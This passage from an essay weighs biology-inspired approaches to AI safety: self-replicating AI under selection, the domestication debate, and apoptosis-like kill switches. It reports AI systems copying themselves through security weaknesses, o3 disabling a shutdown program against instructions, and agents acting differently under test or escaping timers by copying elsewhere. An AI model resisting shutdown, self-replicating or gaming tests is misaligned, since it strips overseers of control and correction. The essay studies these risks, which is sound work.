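So far, a person has written the test and a program has made the copies. Some researchers worry about AI systems that copy themselves, vary and compete without such a test or program. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argued in 2023 that competition between companies and between armies already works like natural selection. He argued that organisations will copy the AI systems that serve them best, change them and drop the rest. They will also face pressure to give those systems more freedom, because waiting for human approval slows a system down. Hendrycks expects this process to favour systems that preserve themselves, gather resources and seek dominance, even if nobody wants those traits.

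*Evolvable AI*, by the evolutionary biologists Müller and Szathmáry and the AI researcher Steels, distinguishes two scenarios. In a "breeder" scenario, people decide what counts as success and control reproduction. In an "ecosystem" scenario, copies of AI systems multiply in an open environment, and whatever spreads best becomes common.

The second can happen in very simple systems. Around 1990, the ecologist Thomas Ray filled a simulated computer, called Tierra, with copies of an 80-instruction program that did nothing but reproduce. Shorter programs soon evolved that lacked copying instructions and used their neighbours'. Other programs then evolved to exploit these parasites. Ray had not programmed any of this, and none of the programs was intelligent.

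Attempts to wipe out such a population tend to select for copies that are good at escaping. Suppose a clean-up deletes 99% of ordinary copies but only half of a rare variant that makes up one copy in 10,000. Each clean-up makes the variant 50 times more common relative to ordinary copies. If both kinds multiply equally fast between clean-ups, the variant makes up about 0.5% of the survivors after one round, 20% after two and more than 90% after three. Antibiotics select for resistant bacteria in the same way. In *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, where Szathmáry works, adds that AI could evolve faster than bacteria, because it could pass on what it had learned and redesign itself instead of relying on chance mutations.

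Harm may not require intelligence. Rabies is only a virus, yet it changes the behaviour of mammals. Hossaini (2025), in *Modelling the Threat from AI*, argues that the more likely danger is a machine that obtains its own energy and reproduces, as bacteria do, even if it is stupid. *Robot Evolution* similarly argues that evolving robots with the intelligence of animals could do significant harm, especially if they cooperated as ants do.

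This usefully corrects the assumption that only a superintelligent AI could be dangerous. But a robot that builds other robots would need materials, parts and something like a factory, whereas a bacterium needs only a little sugar and a few minerals. Hossaini proposes banning machines that draw energy directly from their surroundings. That ban would seem to cover a solar-powered weather station but miss software that copies itself onto other people's computers. It seems better to restrict reproduction.

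### Does it help that people are the breeders?

In *The Selfish Machine*, a reply to Hendrycks, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich argue that AI is being domesticated. Wolves became dogs because people chose which animals bred, and companies likewise choose obedient, helpful AI because customers and regulators want it. Selection therefore doesn't automatically produce selfishness. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry applies this argument to the Darwin Gödel Machine, which Müller and his co-authors see as a step towards an ecosystem. He points out that people chose the tests that largely determine which agents reproduce, and that none reproduce in the wild. He also notes that decades of selecting chess programs for skill haven't made them harder to control.

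This seems right about present systems, and it is a serious problem for the claim that market competition amounts to blind natural selection. Müller and his co-authors object that farmers selected cows for milk and sheep for wool, traits that don't affect the farmer's control over them, while developers select AI for intelligence, which might affect theirs. The chess programs are a weak answer to this objection, because skill at chess doesn't help a program deceive its owners or copy itself, and skill at programming is more relevant to both.

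Breeders also have to be able to see the trait they are selecting for. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) warn that developers will have to judge complex systems by their behaviour, which makes rare failures easy to miss. If a system does something disastrous in one task out of 10,000, a test of 1,000 tasks has about a 90% chance of missing it. Boudry answers in *What Does AI Want?* that breeders have always judged animals by what they could see, without knowing any genetics. That is true, but a dog behaves much the same whether or not anyone is choosing which dogs to breed, while an AI system may behave differently when it is being tested.

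In one of Lehman's stories, Charles Ofria wanted to stop digital organisms from evolving to reproduce faster. He tested each mutant separately and removed any that reproduced faster than its parent. This worked for a while, but then reproduction sped up again. The organisms had no intelligence and no intention to deceive him, but they had evolved to respond to differences between the test and their normal surroundings, and reproduced quickly only outside the test. Faster reproduction spread even though Ofria had complete control over which organisms survived and was selecting against it.

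Domestication also requires that animals can't easily breed without their owners' permission, but once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy and modify it. Boudry compares this to the many separate breeders who produced different kinds of dog, and says that a model bred by criminals still reflects human intentions. This supports his point about blind selection, but such a model could still harm people. Müller and colleagues also cite tests in which AI systems copied themselves without an explicit prompt to do so, or by exploiting security weaknesses. They acknowledge that evolution did not cause this copying. Evolution would also require the copies to vary in inherited ways that affect how well they spread.

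Both sides agree that AI reproducing without supervision would be dangerous, and Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. He still doubts that they would end civilisation, because defenders have kept up with computer viruses for decades and parasites rarely exterminate their hosts. The record of defending against viruses is fairly reassuring for simple programs, but less so for agents that can study the defences and rewrite themselves. Boudry acknowledges one exception to his general rule about evolution, the large animals that our ancestors hunted to extinction.

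Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, suggest checking each system for five properties: whether it can create new copies by itself, whether changes to its prompts, memory or code persist, whether it has ways of producing variation, whether something selects among the variants, and whether it can act on the outside world, for example by renting computers. The Darwin Gödel Machine has inheritance, variation and selection, but its copies run in a sealed environment under a procedure that the agents can't change. An agent with the same abilities, a payment card and a cloud account could have all five properties.

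## Why might natural selection's solutions fail in artificial agents?

The most basic reason to doubt that natural selection's solutions will suit AI is that it favours whatever leaves more descendants, which can produce results that nobody would want. Karl Sims had a similar problem when he bred simulated creatures for speed and got towers that fell over. Organisms also work under limits that machines don't share, some of their features solve no problem, and many of their safeguards depend on particular surroundings.

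### Parasites are solutions too

*Toxoplasma gondii*, a single-celled parasite, reproduces sexually only in cats but also infects rodents, which then take more risks. Roth-Nebelsick (2022), in *How much biology is in the product?*, considers it very likely that the parasite evolved this effect because it leads cats to eat more infected rodents. The parasite steers a much more complex animal very effectively, but this ability would be undesirable in a chatbot. Deception and aggression are also common in nature because they often help animals leave descendants.

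Mineault and colleagues propose copying the brain selectively to keep such human faults out of AI. They think this is easiest for a team that copies the brain's task or its algorithm. A detailed simulation of neurons would reproduce the faults too, and removing them would require tools that don't yet exist for understanding and steering the simulation.

Selective copying can work very well. The parasitic wasp *Megarhyssa nortoni* drills into rotting trees to reach the larvae of other wasps. Its drill is about a millimetre wide and so long that it would buckle if the wasp just pushed. *Biomimetics with Trade-Offs* (Vincent, 2023) explains that the drill has three parts that slide along one another. Two grip the sides of the hole with backward-pointing teeth, steadying the third as it moves deeper. Ferdinando Rodriguez y Baena at Imperial College London used the same arrangement in a probe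 that can steer through the brain around blood vessels. The engineers had no need to copy the wasp's parasitism, and they also used soft plastic instead of a stiff material and X-ray maps instead of sense organs.

A mental ability may be hard to separate from the uses it had in the animal that evolved it. Mineault and colleagues want to copy theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe and want. A nurse needs it to notice that a patient has misunderstood the dose, but a swindler also needs it to deceive a victim. Leaving out deception would require controlling what an agent uses the ability for, which is the original alignment problem.

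### Limits that machines don't share

A plant has to carry water and sugar between its leaves and its stem. A separate pipe for every leaf would give the shortest routes, but shared pipes use less material. Vincent reports that tomato plants strike the best balance between route length and material. That balance is best for a plant, but an engineer with very cheap pipe should run a separate one to every leaf.

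Brains evolved under similar limits. Energy is scarce, so only a small share of neurons can be very active at once. The genome is also small, as Anthony Zador pointed out in 2019. Human DNA has about 3 billion letters, or 750 megabytes of data. The brain has roughly 100 trillion connections, about 17,000 for every bit of DNA. Genes can therefore supply general rules for wiring a brain but can't specify every connection, and each animal has to learn much of what its parents knew. AI developers don't face this limit, because they can copy every weight of a trained network in minutes.

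Evolution also has to work with existing parts. In 1977 the biologist François Jacob compared it to a tinkerer who makes things from whatever is lying around. Lungs began as a pouch of the gullet, which is why food and air still share part of the throat and people sometimes choke. An engineer who copied the throat would also copy the choking hazard.

The best reply is that limits can lead to good general designs. Zador argues that a small genome forces evolution to find wiring rules that work in many situations. His group tested the idea in 2024 by generating a network's weights from a far smaller set of numbers, and found that the network could recognise simple images fairly well before any training of its own. This is decent evidence for the reply, but it doesn't support copying designs that only save something a machine has plenty of. The bitter lesson suggests that cheaper computing will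 make more of those designs obsolete.

### What the 12% figure measures

Vincent, Bogatyreva and colleagues (2006), in *Biomimetics*, tried to compare the principles that biology and technology use to solve problems, and found only 12% similarity.

Their method came from TRIZ, a system for inventors that the Soviet engineer Genrich Altshuller based on a huge number of patents. TRIZ treats a problem as a conflict in which improving one feature makes another worse, as when thickening a wall makes it stronger but heavier. Altshuller listed 39 features and 40 "inventive principles", such as dividing an object into segments, and drew up a matrix showing which principles had resolved each kind of conflict.

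Bogatyrev and Bogatyreva, who co-wrote the 2006 paper, describe the comparison in more detail in *TRIZ Evolution Trends in Biological and Technological Design Strategies* (2009). The team grouped Altshuller's features into six fields: substance, structure, energy, information, space and time. This gave a smaller matrix with 36 boxes. They filled one copy from Altshuller's matrix and another from an analysis of 500 biological phenomena and about 2,500 conflicts, at every scale from cells to ecosystems. On a scale where 1 means identical, the similarity between the two matrices was 0.12.

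Counting entries gives a rough check of this score. In the box for conflicts between one substance and another, technology and biology have six principles each. Two of the ten different principles, porous materials and composites, appear in both. Across all 36 boxes, 33 of 301 entries match, or 11%, which is close to the published figure. Picking principles at random, with each equally likely, would give about 19 matches, so the overlap is greater than chance but still small.

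The figure is weaker evidence against biomimicry than it sounds. Bogatyrev and Bogatyreva found all 40 of Altshuller's principles in living things, so biology and technology differ mainly in which principles they apply to which conflict. Comparing two branches of engineering on the same scale would also help put the figure in context. Vincent himself wrote in 2023 that he knew of no record of which patents Altshuller had examined, and that nobody had tested statistically whether the categories overlap or leave gaps.

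The kinds of solution differed too. *Organismal Design and Biomimetics* reports that in the 2006 comparison, technology relied on energy about 60% of the time and biology about 5%. Biology made more use of information and structure. This difference gives furnace designers a good reason to study nature, but AI developers already work mainly with information and structure. The 12% figure also doesn't measure how often a copied mechanism will work.

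### Features that solve no problem

Engineers who copy a feature usually assume that selection has made it good at something. Gould and Lewontin (1979), in *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm*, attacked the same assumption among biologists. Their main example was the spandrels of St Mark's in Venice, the tapering triangular spaces between the rounded arches that support the central dome. A dome on rounded arches always leaves such spaces, but artists filled these with pictures of an evangelist and a man pouring water that fit so well that a visitor might think the builders made the spaces for them.

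Some traits of living things are by-products of selection for other traits. Breeders who select animals only for tameness often get a set of other changes as well, such as floppy ears. An engineer who copied one of these side effects into a robot would not make the robot tame.

Gould and Lewontin complained that biologists accepted plausible stories without testing them. David Barash, for example, put a stuffed male bluebird near two nests while the resident males were away. The returning males attacked it fiercely before there were eggs in the nest, but much less afterwards. Barash concluded that males guard their mates most closely when a rival could still father the chicks. But he had shown the same males the same stuffed bird three times, so they may have learned that it was harmless. He could have checked by showing it to other males for the first time after the eggs arrived. AI researchers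 make a similar mistake when they credit a brain-like component for a system's performance without trying an ordinary component in its place.

In 2005, Mercedes-Benz modelled a concept car on the boxfish because the fish was thought to have low drag and a shape that kept it on course. Sam Van Wassenbergh and colleagues later found no evidence of low drag or of much stabilising effect. They also pointed out that boxfish spend their time turning in the narrow gaps of a reef, so they would waste energy fighting a shape that kept them straight. Mercedes still reported very low drag for the car, which its engineers could measure in a wind tunnel whether or not the fish had low drag.

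A copied feature can therefore be useful even if biologists have misunderstood it. Roth-Nebelsick gives the example of the floating fern *Salvinia*, whose leaf hairs can hold a layer of air under water for days. Engineers hope to use similar surfaces to reduce drag on ships, although nobody has established how the air layer benefits the fern. She accepts such borrowings but says they have no further ties to biology. An engineer who copies a feature this way can't use millions of years of evolution as evidence that it will perform well.

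This reply is much weaker when applied to safety, because no test measures an agent's motives the way a wind tunnel measures drag. Without a good measurement, an engineer has to rely more on the biological explanation, so a mistake in that explanation matters more.

### Safeguards outside the brain

Even an exact copy of the parts of the brain that make people fairly safe to live with might not make an AI system safe, since people's good behavior also depends on the conditions around them. Everyone dies, so even a dictator's rule ends. Thomas Hobbes observed in 1651 that the weakest person can kill the strongest, by trickery or by joining with others. It takes about two decades to raise one more adult, so nobody can quickly produce an army of copies.

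Kinship matters too. In 1964 the biologist William Hamilton worked out when selection favours helping a relative at a cost to oneself:

rb > c

where r is how closely the two are related, b is the benefit to the relative and c is the cost to the helper, both counted in offspring. Full siblings have an r of 0.5. If helping a sibling costs an animal one offspring but gives the sibling three more, selection favours helping, because 0.5 × 3 is more than 1.

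People and AI agents aren't related, so kin selection wouldn't lead agents to care about people. Copies of one agent, like identical twins, have a relatedness (r) of 1. If agents reproduced and competed without supervision, selection could favour those that made sacrifices for their own copies, even at people's expense.

Copying also changes how failures are distributed. Suppose each of 10,000 people has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of becoming dangerous. There will usually be no more than two such people, and the others can deal with them. Now suppose an AI system has a 1 in 10,000 chance of having a dangerous flaw, and its owner runs 10,000 exact copies. The average number of dangerous agents is the same, but the actual number will be either zero or 10,000. Exact copying also has an advantage, since a developer can test one copy to learn about the rest and then correct them all at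 once, which no parent or government can do with people.

Computer scientist Baldi and AI safety researcher Segerie list the layers of protection that evolution and societies have built against dangerous people, and match each layer with a counterpart in AI.

| Layer | For people | For AI |
|---|---|---|
| Genes | Innate empathy and reluctance to hurt others | Network designs with a built-in moral bias, which nobody yet knows how to make |
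| Parents | Example, reward and punishment | Training on chosen examples and people's ratings |
| Principles | Short codes such as the Ten Commandments | A written "constitution" for the model |
| Law | Detailed rules for each area of life | Detailed rules that the model looks up when relevant |
| Society | People watching one another and expecting reasons | AI systems monitoring one another, and lie detectors |
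| Enforcement | Police, prison and the death penalty | Confinement, kill switches and perhaps AI police |

Of the influences that keep people well behaved, only the genetic ones are in the brain from birth. Parents and principles work by changing the brain, while law, society and enforcement work largely from outside it. Even a perfect copy of a well-behaved adult's brain would therefore lack the neighbours, courts and police that help keep that adult well behaved.

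Some of the analogies are loose. Baldi and Segerie describe constitutional AI mainly as putting principles into a model's instructions, though Anthropic, which introduced the method, uses the principles in training. Prison and the death penalty work partly by frightening people who haven't yet committed a crime. An agent might not fear punishment, or might have other copies running elsewhere.

Baldi and Segerie admit several limits. Neither nature nor upbringing has made people entirely safe. AI copies can share new information with one another in ways that brains can't. Children learn values and skills together over about twenty years, whereas developers usually train a model first and align it afterwards, all in about a year. Confining a dangerous system also requires knowing what it can do, which is hard to measure. Baldi and Segerie even suggest that people perhaps shouldn't be made completely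 safe, because they may need some aggression to fight new enemies, including AI. This reasoning doesn't justify making AI systems aggressive.

### Expecting no more than good behaviour

Ali Minai, an engineer at the University of Cincinnati, thinks it is a mistake to expect complete alignment from any agent with general intelligence. In *Bounded Alignment*, Minai (2025) argues that such agents will come to resemble animals, so people should expect no more from them than from well-behaved humans and trained animals. He adapts the idea of bounded rationality, in which people settle for good-enough decisions because their time and knowledge are limited. An agent with bounded alignment behaves in ways that are almost always acceptable to almost everyone it affects.

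According to Minai, even a robot waiter or nursing-home attendant would need imagination, motives of its own and the ability to keep learning, because nobody can foresee every situation or rule out every harmful way to carry out an order. These qualities would also let it deceive, disobey and hurt people. He calls such abilities "features, not bugs" for an intelligent agent in a dangerous world. Bogatyrev and Bogatyreva illustrate the problem of unpredictability with an example from the zoologist Konrad Lorenz. Someone who hits a ball with a stick can predict fairly well where it will land, but a dog hit with the same stick might run away, bite or freeze.

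Minai probably exaggerates how much generality useful work requires, since some restaurants already use simple robots to carry dishes. His argument also concerns what an agent could do, not what it would want to do, and the two can differ, since most adults could poison a neighbour but very few try.

A more serious problem is that Minai's definition limits how often an agent misbehaves but not how badly. Suppose a million agents each take 1,000 actions a day, and 99.99% of those actions are acceptable. That still leaves 100,000 unacceptable actions a day, and one of them could be a disaster. People tolerate a similar failure rate in one another partly because a single person can usually do only limited damage. Minai expects AI agents to lack animal-like family ties, age differently and copy their minds easily, so trained dogs are a poor guide to their safety. He acknowledges that people may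 be no more able to control a much more intelligent AI than chimpanzees are to control people.

Minai's objection, unlike the others, leads him to recommend copying more of biology. He wants people and agents to be similar enough to understand each other, and he wants developers to teach values in stages from the start, as parents do. He compares today's practice, in which developers align a model after most of its training, to civilising an adult raised by wolves. There is some support for teaching values early. In 2023 Tomasz Korbak and colleagues found that small language models produced less offensive text when feedback shaped their training from the beginning than when it came only at the end. However, reducing offensive text is a much easier problem than shaping an agent's motives.

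### Could an agent die like a cell?

Programmed cell death is a good proposal to check against these objections because it is one of the body's main safeguards and engineers already copy it in apoptotic computing. In that approach, software shuts down unless a signal keeps it running.

Tens of billions of cells in an adult human destroy themselves every day. Nearly every cell contains enzymes that can take it apart, and survival signals from neighbouring cells keep these enzymes inactive. If an infected or damaged cell fails to destroy itself, immune cells can often trigger its death.

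Hamilton's rule helps explain why cells evolved to die to protect the body. A skin cell normally has no descendants that outlive the body, so its genes reach the next generation only through eggs or sperm, which come from the same family of nearly identical cells. Because relatedness (r) among these cells is almost 1, a cell that dies to protect the body loses almost nothing in evolutionary terms. An AI agent meets only some of the conditions that make cell death work.

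| Condition in a body | Does an AI agent meet it? |
|---|---|
| Each cell can destroy itself | Yes, if developers build this in, though someone who copies the agent might remove it |
| Other cells control the survival signal | Only if the agent can't produce or steal the signal |
| A cell gains nothing by outliving its usefulness | Often not, because an agent may get more of its task done by staying on |
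| A cell can't foresee its death and plan to avoid it | Not if the agent is capable |
| The body can replace the cell | Usually, but not if a hospital depends on that agent |
| Immune cells can kill a cell that won't die | Only if a separate system can stop the agent |
| A cell can't survive outside the body | Not if the agent can copy itself to another computer |

The most worrying condition for an agent to fail is that, like a cell, it gains nothing by surviving. In 2025 Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI abilities, gave language models a series of maths problems and warned them that their computer would shut down before they finished. OpenAI's o3 sometimes disabled the shutdown program, even when it was told to allow the shutdown. Training to complete tasks could be enough to cause this, even without a survival instinct.

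Adding more copies of a safeguard helps less against an agent that can plan. Elephants have about 20 copies of TP53, a gene that helps trigger the death of damaged cells, while humans have one. The extra copies may partly explain why elephants get so little cancer for their size, because mutations occur at random and are unlikely to disable every copy. An agent that found a way around one shutdown timer could use the same method on 19 identical timers.

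Most cancers die with their host, but one dog cancer has outlived the dog in which it began by thousands of years, by spreading to other dogs through mating. An agent that copied itself to someone else's computer would similarly escape its timer.

Minai considers kill switches futile and counterproductive, but he has in mind millions of independent agents loose in the world. Programmed death is more promising for an agent that runs only on its operator's computers, does work that another copy could take over, and can't access the timer. Developers could test this by giving the agent a task that it can finish only by running past its scheduled shutdown.
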